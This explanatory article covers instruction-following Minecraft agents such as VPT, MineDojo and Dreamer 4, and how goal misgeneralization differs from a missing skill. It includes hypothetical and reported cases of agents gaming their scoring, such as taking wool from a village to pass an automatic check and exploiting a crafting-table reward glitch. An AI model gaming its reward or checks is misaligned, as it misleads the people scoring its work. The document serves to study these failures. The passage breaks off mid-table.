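# Minecraft agents that follow instructions: pretraining on video and language, and what it does for their goals

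## Minecraft, pretrained agents, and the difference between a wrong goal and a missing skill

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, gather and build in a world of cubic blocks. Artificial intelligence researchers have long used it as a testing ground. Since 2022 they have built agents (programs that play the game) from models first trained on internet video, text, or both, and given them instructions in words. When such an agent fails at a request, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but use it for something else. Telling these two cases apart takes some knowledge of the game.

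### The rules of the game

The game generates its terrain from a random seed as the player walks, so one player may start in a forest and another in a desert with no tree in sight. An agent cannot memorise a route to what it needs. In survival mode, the player starts with no items and has to keep its health and hunger bars from running out. Monsters appear at night and in dark places, and a player who dies drops everything and starts again from a fixed point.

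Progress follows a technology tree, the order in which tools and materials unlock one another. The player hits a tree until it yields a log, turns the log into planks, and uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player can make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. A furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds for a diamond pickaxe. Later, the player can go through an obsidian portal to the Nether, an underworld, and then on to the End, where the Ender Dragon lives. The credits roll after the player kills the dragon, but the game continues afterward.

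The dragon is the nearest thing to an ending, but nobody has to fight it. Many players build houses, keep animals or explore, and the game has no overall score to rank one of these above another. Researchers therefore have to supply the goal themselves, through a reward, a demonstration or a sentence. The people in their training videos were also pursuing many different goals, most of them unstated.

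### Keyboard and mouse, or code

An agent under native control sees the screen and acts through key presses and mouse movements, as a person does. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) ran their agents this way at 20 actions a second, and crafting meant opening a menu and dragging items into the right slots. Even collecting a single log takes about 60 attack actions in a row once the agent is facing the tree. An agent that tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to attack would succeed with probability (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion. Baker and colleagues report that a proficient human takes a median of 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make a crafting table, 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) to make stone tools, and more than 20 minutes (24,000 actions) to make diamond tools.

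An agent that acts through code avoids most of this. It writes a program that calls a bot library such as Mineflayer, and the library does the walking, aiming and clicking. One line of code requesting a wooden axe replaces all the work with menus and cursor. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also gave its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, the state of the game as text: inventory, equipment, nearby blocks and creatures, type of landscape, time of day, health, hunger and position.

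A native agent has to recognise a sheep from a patch of pale pixels, while an agent with a text feed reads the word "sheep" in a list. If the native agent attacks the wrong animal, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may have failed to recognise the right animal. An agent that reads text and acts through code mostly avoids errors of perception, so its mistakes are usually in the plan or the program, as when GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist. Wang and colleagues chose not to compare their agent directly with agents that work from pixels, because theirs relied on Mineflayer's high-level commands.

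The agents fall into several families. VPT, from OpenAI, learned from online video to predict what human players do next. This yields a behavioural prior, which is a policy that does not yet have a goal or reward. MineDojo's agents learned from a reward that measures how well video of their behaviour matches a sentence. STEVE-1 builds on VPT and follows short text instructions. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are first trained on images and text, then learn to output actions. Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, belongs to a family in which a language model plans or writes code.

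### What counts as a wrong goal

The clearest case of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional game of running and jumping that is much simpler than Minecraft. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agent started at the left of each level, and during training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

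The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward in every training level, so the reward alone could not determine which one the agent would learn. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

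Further experiments were needed to establish which wrong goal the agent had, since it might, for example, have learned to head for the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and in all 114 trials it kept moving right, which suggests that its goal was "go right" rather than "go to the wall". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and made the coin invisible at test time. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident. The result was slightly less clear-cut for Langosco and colleagues, whose agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

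A small change to training greatly reduced the failure: placing the coin at random in 2% of levels. Shah and colleagues also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Both groups already knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Take a stretch of behaviour, τ, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward R; on the other, it is a "device" that runs some fixed policy d without optimizing anything:

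P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over possible rewards R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over possible policies d

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and the "agent" explanation makes its behaviour more probable, on average, than the "device" explanation does. The calculation worked well on a small grid, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and got lost elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so judging a Minecraft policy has to rely on less formal comparisons.

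Shah and colleagues widened the definition of goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning. The wider definition is needed for Minecraft because several Minecraft agents learn mainly by behaviour cloning, the copying of recorded actions, which involves no reward. Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but does not perform it, and performs some other task well. They attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour, and do not claim that it represents a goal internally or has anything like a desire.

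It is difficult to say when an agent is "capable" of a task. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get it to do the task well. They call this definition provisional, and it leaves quite a lot of room for interpretation with pretrained agents. Baker and colleagues' VPT model initially learned to make crafting tables, but it made stone tools only after further training on narrower sets of recordings. Whether it was already "capable" of making stone tools depends on how much training counts as a little.

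### One request and four ways to fail it

Suppose someone tells an agent to "get wool from a sheep without killing it". The intended method is shearing. Shears take two iron ingots, according to the gaming site Sportskeeda, so the player must first have progressed far enough to obtain iron. In the Java Edition, the player then holds the shears and right-clicks the sheep, according to DigMinecraft's *How to Shear a Sheep in Minecraft*. According to the Minecraft Wiki, shearing an adult sheep yields one to three blocks of wool, which the sheep regrows by eating grass, while killing an unshorn sheep yields one. Killing is the poorer method, but it needs no tools.

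A **capability failure** is the simplest outcome. The agent has never managed to smelt iron for shears, so it finds a sheep, clicks at it with an empty hand and gets nothing. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as capability failures. An observer can learn very little about the agent's goal from such a run.

Suppose the agent now has shears and uses them properly when told "use the shears on the sheep". Suppose also that its training scored every request correctly, but every request that mentioned wool could be satisfied by killing a sheep. "Do what the sentence asks" and "kill a sheep when the sentence mentions wool" would then have received the same scores on those requests. If the agent is now told to get wool from a sheep "without killing it", but kills the sheep with a sword and collects its one block of wool, that is **goal misgeneralization**,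 because the agent could have sheared the sheep and its training signal was correct, but it competently did something else.

**Specification gaming** requires a flaw in the scoring. Suppose the designers check automatically that the agent holds wool and that no sheep has died. The agent could get full marks without going near an animal by taking a wool block from a shepherd's house in a village, one of several sources the wiki lists besides sheep. Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is wrong, from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is right but consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues add a practical sign, which is that an agent gaming its reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. The agent that takes the wool block passes the designers' test, but the agent with the sword would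 fail any correct test.

Finally, an agent told to get wool without killing the sheep may shear the sheep, collect the wool and then kill the animal for its meat. This is an **ambiguous instruction**. It can fairly be read as forbidding the agent to kill the sheep for its wool or as forbidding it to kill the sheep at all, and the agent followed the reading that the speaker did not mean. The remedy is to word the instruction more clearly. CoinRun has no counterpart because its agent receives no instructions.

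Real cases are harder to classify than these examples. An observer who finds a dead sheep and an agent holding wool cannot tell which label applies. The agent may have had no shears and fallen back on what it could do, it may have a misgeneralized goal, or its reward may have counted only wool. To distinguish these explanations, someone has to put shears in the agent's hand and repeat the request, ask for shearing in plain words, and check how training scored such requests. Where nobody has done this, **goal substitution** is a more cautious term. It means that the agent did something other than what was asked, usually something easier or more common in its training data, and that the cause is unknown.

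### Why an instruction makes the question harder

The CoinRun agent had to learn one goal, but an agent that follows instructions has the larger task of learning which goal each instruction refers to. The CoinRun policy is π(a | o), the probability of an action a given what the agent has observed, o. An instruction-following policy is π(a | o, g), where g is either the instruction itself or a goal embedding, a vector that represents the requested outcome. Training covers only some pairings of instruction and scene, and rules other than "follow the instruction" also fit those pairings.

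One such rule is to ignore the sentence and do whatever players usually do in that spot. If most players who stand in front of a tree cut it down, an agent that follows this rule will pass a test of "chop a tree" in a forest without using the words. Another is to react to a single word, so that "wool" triggers the same behaviour regardless of the rest of the sentence. Langosco and colleagues expect stand-in goals to be easier to learn than the intended goal, or to come with more frequent reward, and they note that complex environments contain many of them. Minecraft's technology tree offers many candidates. Logs are a step towards most tools, so an agent that tends to collect logs will appear to follow a wide range of requests.

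One success is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following its instruction. In CoinRun, experimenters only had to move the coin. With an instructed agent, they have to vary the scene and the instruction separately. Changing only the instruction shows whether the agent, facing the same sheep, does something different when told something different.

Pretraining on language should help an agent understand a phrase like "without killing it", which appears in many of the texts a language model is trained on. But the agent may still fail to carry out the request, because the language model may interpret it correctly and then pass it to a low-level controller whose only learned response to a sheep is to hit it.

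## What Video PreTraining learned from watching people play

People have uploaded an enormous amount of Minecraft footage, but the videos do not record which keys the player pressed, and behaviour cloning needs that information. In 2022, Baker and colleagues paid a small number of people to record their key presses as they played, trained a model on those recordings to infer actions from video, and used it to label other players' videos. OpenAI presented the result as a step towards agents that can use computers in general, since other software also uses a keyboard and mouse.

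### Labelling 70,000 hours of video

The contractors came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. They played a modified copy of the game that recorded the screen and their inputs 20 times a second. Baker and colleagues mostly told them to play survival mode as they normally would, though in some recordings the task was to collect as much wood as possible. The researchers used 1,962 hours of this play to train the inverse dynamics model, a network with about 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

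The model takes in a clip of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and infers the action at every frame. It learns the probability

p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

where a_t is the action at time t and o_1 to o_T are all the frames in the clip, including those that come after t. A policy that has to play the game only sees the frames up to t.

The later frames make the job much easier. If cracks appear on a log between one frame and the next, a model given both frames only has to learn how the game responds to buttons to infer that the player was holding down attack. Without the second frame, it has to predict whether the player means to chop the tree, walk past it or open the inventory, which is harder because players' intentions vary far more than the game's mechanics.

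On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found it about 100 times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. They also trained inverse dynamics models on smaller sets of recordings and cloned a new policy from each model's labels. The policies crafted nothing when the inverse dynamics model had trained on less than 10 hours of recordings, and improved little when it had trained on more than 100. They had therefore collected more data than they needed, since 100 hours of contractor play, at about $2,000, would have been nearly as good.

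Searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of unlabelled video. Many of the videos had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture, or showed a different game mode. Baker and colleagues paid workers to sort 8,800 still images, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to cut the collection to about 70,000 hours of clean survival play. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame. Many of the searches were for tutorials, fresh starts and first episodes, so the collection probably leans towards the early game.

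The last step was ordinary behaviour cloning, which minimises this loss over the policy's weights θ:

min over θ of Σ −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), summed over t = 1 to T, where a_t ~ p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

The loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action that the inverse dynamics model inferred. That model infers the action from the whole clip, while the policy has to predict it from the past alone. The loss includes no reward or goal, so the players' goals affect training only through the actions they took. The labels don't record whether a player was building a house or looking for diamonds.

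The policy also doesn't copy people exactly. People press nothing about 35% of the time, but early versions of the policy often idled for 95% of their actions. Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting the idle frames from the training data. The final policy had 0.5 billion parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

### What the prior does when nobody gives it a goal

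Baker and colleagues ran this behavioural prior in fresh worlds for 60 minutes, or 72,000 actions, at a time. It chopped trees, turned logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, killed zombies at night, made dyes from flowers and took items from village chests. Sometimes it climbed by jumping and placing a block under itself, a common trick among players.

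The VPT prior had learned a wide range of behaviors but rarely made much progress with any of them. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, re-ran the prior and found that it obtained a log in 82% of hour-long episodes, planks in 31% and a crafting table in 1.7%. When it got a log, it took nine minutes on average. At a 1.7% success rate, an average of 0.19 crafting tables would require about 11 in each successful episode, so the two groups' tests probably differed in some way.

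That is roughly what imitating many different players should produce. Some players in the videos went straight for wood while others wandered, and a policy that reproduces this mixture may not finish a task that one of them would have finished. Nobody asked the prior to make a crafting table, so when it fails to make one, this is neither a clear capability failure nor a sign of a wrong goal.

The prior's unprompted behaviour is also a poor guide to its skills. A 71-million-parameter version played better than the 0.5-billion one and even made a few wooden tools, but after further training on contractor recordings, the largest model did best. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had become tuned to visual peculiarities of web video, and adjusted quickly once they trained on footage from the game engine used for testing. The 0.5-billion model's unprompted play also stopped improving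 a third of the way through pretraining, but versions from later in pretraining kept getting better results after fine-tuning, so the model was still learning skills that it did not use unprompted.

### Fine-tuning on narrower recordings

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the prior by training it further on two smaller datasets. One was about 3,000 hours of early play, taken from the first five minutes of web videos whose descriptions suggested a new world. The other was about 420 hours of play in which contractors had 10 minutes per attempt to build a simple house from wood, sand and dirt.

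After training on the early-game videos, the policy collected 4.3 times as many logs as before and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but it showed no new behaviour. After training on the house-building recordings, it made 213 times as many crafting tables, from a very low base, and began to make wooden and then stone tools.

The difference probably arises because many contractors started the house task by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, commonly in the first two minutes, so the recordings are full of these actions. The recordings also include the players' true key presses and were made in the engine used for testing. Neither collection gave the policy a goal as an input. Fine-tuning changed the policy's default behavior to whatever the people in the new recordings had been doing.

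Pretraining still mattered. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models on the house recordings, each pretrained on more data than the last, and only the model pretrained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. However, that model was also the largest, with 0.5 billion parameters against 71 million for the rest, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more video from that of a bigger network.

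### Paying for diamonds

For reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues chose a single goal, getting a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting a new world. They used a smaller version of the prior, with about 248 million parameters, to save computing power. They rewarded the agent for every item on the way to the pickaxe, up to the quantity a human player might need.

| Stage | Points for the full quantity of each item | Items and quantities |
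|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 1 | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 blocks of cobblestone, and one each of the crafting table, furnace, wooden pickaxe and stone pickaxe |
| Coal | 2 | 5 pieces of coal, 16 torches |
| Iron | 4 | 3 blocks of iron ore, 3 ingots, one iron pickaxe |
| Diamond | 8 | 3 diamonds, one diamond pickaxe |

The agent earns each item's points in equal shares, so one log brings 1/8 of a point and one block of iron ore brings 4/3. This split stops the agent from piling up planks when it should be making a table. All the items before diamonds are worth 24 points in total. Rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no upper limit, and extra ones earn points at the same rate.

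Even rewarding so many intermediate steps can encourage the wrong behavior. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down. But that leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a table to make a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first would take longer but keep it available. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes a glitch that let the agent collect the crafting-table reward without getting a usable table.

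The reward alone would also destroy much of what the prior had learned. The prior has seen people smelt iron, and may have some latent ability to do it, but early in training the agent never gets as far as a furnace with ore in hand. Each update that improves tree-chopping can overwrite the smelting skill before it has earned anything. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the prior:

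L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ), where KL(π_pt, π_θ) = Σ π_pt(a | o) · log[π_pt(a | o) / π_θ(a | o)], summed over actions a

Here π_pt is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, and π_θ is the policy in training. The penalty is zero when the two agree and grows when π_θ gives little probability to an action that is likely under π_pt. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% at each of roughly 4,000 updates, ending at about 0.03. The pretrained policy therefore constrains the agent strongly at first and weakly later, when the reward should be able to override human habit.

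The penalty also guides exploration. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agent finds new rewards by chance, but in Minecraft random key presses accomplish almost nothing. An agent that falls back on the prior when it has learned nothing better will at least act roughly as a player would.

Baker and colleagues compared four versions, all with the 248-million-parameter network. The first started from random weights and got almost no reward. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. The second started from the prior and learned every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, for a reward of about 13, but it could not smelt an ingot. The third started from the prior fine-tuned on early-game videos, was trained without the drift penalty, and stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It obtained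 only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before the reward training.

The fourth had both the early-game fine-tuning and the penalty, and reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players with the same objective were 57%, 15% and 12%. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives about the same success rates for the released agent (80%, 20% and 2%).

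These results required about 1.4 million episodes, or some 230,000 hours of play, and each version had only one training run. Still, the gap between the first version and the fourth is far too large to be due to luck. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) showed that an agent, Dreamer 3, could learn to collect diamonds without human data. But Dreamer 3 received its inventory as data and had a single command for each crafting step, as Hafner and colleagues point out, while VPT had to drag items around a menu. The failure from scratch is therefore evidence mainly about learning with the game's native controls.

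The reward gave the agent something that looks like a goal. Jucys and colleagues report that it very consistently heads for the nearest tree, chops four logs and works through the steps towards a diamond pickaxe. It does this in every world, whatever a user might prefer, because it has no input for a request.

### Steering with what players say

Baker and colleagues made a first attempt at such an input. Players often talk while they record, and sometimes say what they are about to do, as in "let's go chop some trees to make a wooden axe". About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions. Baker and colleagues split these videos into 30-second pieces and joined the captions from each piece with the lines just before and after it. They used an OpenAI model to turn this text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, passed the vector through a small network, and added its output to the policy's internal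 signals at every frame. They fine-tuned the smaller prior on this data. They give its size here as 220 million parameters, although it is the same model as in the reinforcement learning experiments.

The policy still learned by behaviour cloning alone. It got no reward for doing what the commentary described, and the words could only help it predict the player's next action slightly better. They helped little when the commentary was about something else or when the screen already made the next action obvious.

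To test the result, Baker and colleagues wrote seven sentences and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each:

- "I'm going to explore" and "I'm going to find water" made the agent travel significantly farther from its starting point.
- "I'm going to collect seeds" led it to collect substantially more wheat seeds than the other sentences did.
- "I'm going to chop wood" increased the number of oak logs.
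- "I'm going to collect dirt" and "I'm going to dig as far as possible" both led to a large amount of dirt, though the second never mentions it.
- "I'm going to make a house" had no visible effect. After watching the videos, Baker and colleagues could not convince themselves that the agent was taking more steps towards a house.

The test varied only the sentence, so it shows that the words changed behaviour. But the successful requests were all for things the prior often does anyway. Requests to pick flowers or hunt animals failed, even though the prior sometimes does both unprompted. Hunting is difficult, so that failure may partly reflect a lack of skill. The failure with flowers is easier to explain by frequency, since players gather them less often than wood or dirt.

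Another experiment came closer to separating skill from goal. Baker and colleagues gave the agent an open crafting window and the materials for several items, then asked for one of them, such as a wooden axe. The request had no significant effect on what the agent made. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was asked for the weaker wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway. The agent could evidently work the menu and did not have to find or gather anything, but it made what players usually make next.

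This is goal substitution. The likely cause is that most players craft the same tools in much the same order early in the game, so the inventory predicts the next item well. A policy trained to predict can therefore do almost as well without using the sentence. The words have more influence in an open field, where a player might plausibly dig, chop or walk on. Baker and colleagues judged the steering too weak to be of practical use.

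### Staying on a ten-minute task with six seconds of memory

VPT's policy can look back over 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The reward-trained agent takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds, so by the time it is looking for iron, the frames showing the trees are long outside that window.

The agent can infer much of what to do next from the player's items, which show how far the task has progressed. For example, a stone pickaxe in the row of items at the bottom of the screen, with no iron pickaxe beside it, suggests that iron ore comes next. Training has stored the order of these steps in the agent's weights. But Jucys and colleagues doubt that a single frame is enough, because the agent copes well when items are in unusual slots or in parts of the inventory that are visible only when the menu is open.

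Jucys and colleagues examined the policy's attention heads to find out what information it uses. The network has four layers with 16 heads each. Each head assigns a weight to every frame in memory and draws more information from the frames with higher weights. The researchers plotted these weights over the first 1,000 frames of an episode. At every moment, some heads concentrated on the last three or four frames. Others kept giving weight to particular earlier frames until those frames dropped out of memory. These included frames where a dirt or cobblestone block broke, and the message the game displays when a player makes a stone pickaxe.

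Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent uses the recent frames to track what it is doing and the key-frames to track which stage of the task it has reached. They rightly call this speculative, because a high attention weight does not prove that a frame affects the action. When they switched off the attention heads' outputs one at a time, the action probabilities barely changed unless the agent was already uncertain.

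Removing the memory altogether had a much larger effect. When the network was reset at every step, so that it saw only the current frame, the agent barely managed to reach a tree, laboriously chopped one log and crafted nothing. Memory is therefore necessary even for short actions. However, the agent had probably seen very little input without memory in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input.

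A temporary loss of memory did less damage. Jucys and colleagues wiped the agent's memory while it was facing a tree by feeding it 128 frames of plain red. The probability of attacking was back near 100% within a few frames of the normal picture returning. Choices about where to turn the camera, which were less certain to begin with, took much longer to recover. Information can also survive past the 128-frame window through the network's internal state, but inserting a single picture of the inventory into an episode changed later action probabilities by only around 0.1%.

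The agent sometimes goes back to an earlier step. In one run, Jucys and colleagues gave it enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They had to run more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and in most of those the agent crafted with the logs and carried on. In another test, they gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which earns about 20 times the reward of a log. It went for the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. They also describe the agent beating a villager to death, apparently after mistaking him for a tree trunk, and they present all of these runs as anecdotes.

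An agent with such a short memory could not retain an instruction given only once, at the start. The speech-conditioned version received its sentence again with every frame, so forgetting does not explain why it followed instructions only weakly.

### What later work did with VPT's data

Baker and colleagues released their model weights and contractor recordings, and both became standard material for later work. *STEVE-1* (2023) used the VPT code to build an agent that follows text. The agent collected 4.4 times as much wood on request as the speech-conditioned model had, in episodes half as long. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) trains on the contractor recordings, which by then included free play, house building and diamond hunts. *GameWAM* (2026) uses the long recordings as they are, and also cuts out clips around recognisable events and pairs them with instructions. These instructions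 match the behaviour more closely than players' chatter does.

Dreamer 4, an agent built by Hafner and colleagues, offers the most detailed comparison with VPT. It trained on 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings and never practised in the real game. It first learned a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of video from the previous frames and the player's actions. The researchers then added a policy, which learned to copy the players, and a reward model, which learned to recognise when a task was complete. Finally, the policy practised by reinforcement learning in video generated by the world model. As with VPT, a penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from the imitation stage.

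Its policy also receives one of 20 numbered tasks as input, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. During the test, the agent follows a fixed list of 25 steps that leads to diamonds. Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item.

| Item | VPT prior | VPT, early-game | Cloning, no task input | Cloning with task input | Gemma 3, cloning with task input | Dreamer 4 |
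|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 81.9 | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 30.6 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 1.7 | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

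Gemma 3 is a vision-language model from Google, which Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned to output actions. The two middle columns are the most informative about goals, because both agents copied the same selection of contractor play and differed only in whether the policy received the next task as input. The success rate for making a stone pickaxe was 8.8% without the task input and 53.8% with it. Much of what looks like missing skill in an agent without a goal may therefore be a lack of direction. However, the tasks were all normal steps towards diamonds, in a normal order. Hafner and colleagues did not ask for a wooden pickaxe when a stone one was available, so the result does not show whether the task input could override habit where the spoken sentence had failed.

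Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found. VPT trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28. Hafner and colleagues also tested the early-game version of VPT and left out the house-building version, which could make stone tools. The VPT agent trained with rewards found diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute episodes, far more often than Dreamer 4, though only after 230,000 hours of practice in the game.

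Dreamer 4 also supports the idea behind the inverse dynamics model, that a small amount of labelled play can make a large amount of unlabelled video useful. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all of the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On one standard measure of image accuracy, its predictions of what an action would do achieved 85% of the gain that came from having all the actions. In another test, they withheld every action from the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different from the ordinary world, and the model still achieved 76% of the gain there. What the model learned about the controls carried over to those regions, but the experiment did not test whether a policy's goals carry over in the same way.

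A later agent needs known actions for only a small part of its training, although it uses somewhat more play in total than Dreamer 4. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) combines a planner that generates video, optionally from a text prompt, with a second model that converts video into keyboard and mouse actions. The planner used about 3,000 hours of recorded play, and the second model used 140 hours in the game.

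## MineDojo and scoring behaviour by its match to a sentence

VPT used online video to learn which actions players take. The same videos can also supply a reward. A model that has learned to measure how well a stretch of play matches a sentence can score an agent's play against a request such as "shear a sheep", and reinforcement learning can then train the agent to raise that score. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) built agents this way. It is a research platform that combines these agents with a suite of tasks and a collection of videos and texts about Minecraft.

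### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

The suite has more than 3,000 tasks. For 1,581 of them, called "programmatic" tasks, a short program reads the game's state and reports success or failure. These tasks cover survival, harvesting, combat and the technology tree. Fan and colleagues generated them from templates by varying details such as the target, starting items and terrain, so many differ only slightly. Harvesting wool is one task if the agent starts with shears and a sheep nearby, and another if it has to make the shears and find the sheep.

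Another 1,560 tasks, called "creative", have no such check, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". The researchers wrote 216 of these themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Some creative tasks require little imagination. "Find an ocean" counts as one because the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are, and searching the whole world for them would take too long.

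The collection contains more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, totalling 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. It also has 6,735 pages from the Minecraft Wiki and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. The agents' training used only the videos and their transcripts.

### How MineCLIP turns a sentence into a reward

The scoring model, MineCLIP, is adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs of video clips and narration. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items, took the words around each match, and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds from the same part of the video. Nobody checked that the clips showed what the players were talking about.

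MineCLIP converts the words into one vector and 16 frames of the clip into another. One version averages the frames, which discards their order. The other combines them with an attention network that can use the order. Training makes the vectors of a clip and its own narration similar, and the vectors of mismatched clips and narration dissimilar. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, write out this contrastive loss:

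NCE(v, t) = exp(v · t⁺ / λ) / Σ exp(v · t / λ), summed over all the texts t in the batch

L = −Σ [log NCE(v, t) + log NCE(t, v)], summed over all the pairs in the batch

Here v is the vector of a clip, t⁺ is the vector of its own narration, and λ is a "temperature" that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The second term does the reverse, comparing one text with all the clips. The loss is small when each clip is much closer to its own narration than to the other narrations. It does not depend on whether the player succeeded. A player may talk about hunting a cow before, during or after the hunt, and the clip counts as a match in each case.

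To produce a reward, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the requested sentence and with several other sentences. A softmax, the same calculation as in the loss, converts the similarities into probabilities. If P is the probability of the requested sentence and N is the number of sentences, the reward at each step is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

so a match no better than chance earns nothing.

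Suppose the agent is holding shears in front of a sheep but has not used them. The similarities in this example are invented and already divided by the temperature.

| Sentence | Invented similarity | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear a sheep | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| Hunt a sheep | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.259 |
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

If the request was "shear a sheep", the reward is 0.705 − 0.333 = 0.372. If it was "hunt a sheep", the reward is zero, because 0.259 is below 0.333. The reward also depends on the other sentences in the list. Without "hunt a sheep", the probability of "shear a sheep" would be 0.953 and the reward 0.453 for the same behaviour. *RL-GPT* (2024), which uses the same kind of reward, compares each request with 31 others.

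The agent in the example earns another 0.372 at every step it stands there, even though it has no wool yet. Each reward also covers only 16 consecutive frames, or 0.8 seconds at the 20 frames a second that VPT used, which is long enough to show a sword swing but rarely a whole hunt. The frames in MineCLIP's training came from clips of 8 to 16 seconds.

### What the agents could do

Fan and colleagues tested 12 tasks in three groups, with one agent trained for each group. On the eight programmatic tasks, the agent received the MineCLIP reward plus a bonus when the game confirmed success. On the four creative tasks, it received only the MineCLIP reward. The agents also trained at intervals to copy their own best attempts. Control was easier for them than for VPT because they received their position and the names of adjacent blocks as data, and chose from 89 simple actions that included no crafting.

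The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the programmatic tasks, averaged over three training runs. The hand-written reward used information from the simulator, such as the distance to the animal.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
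| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
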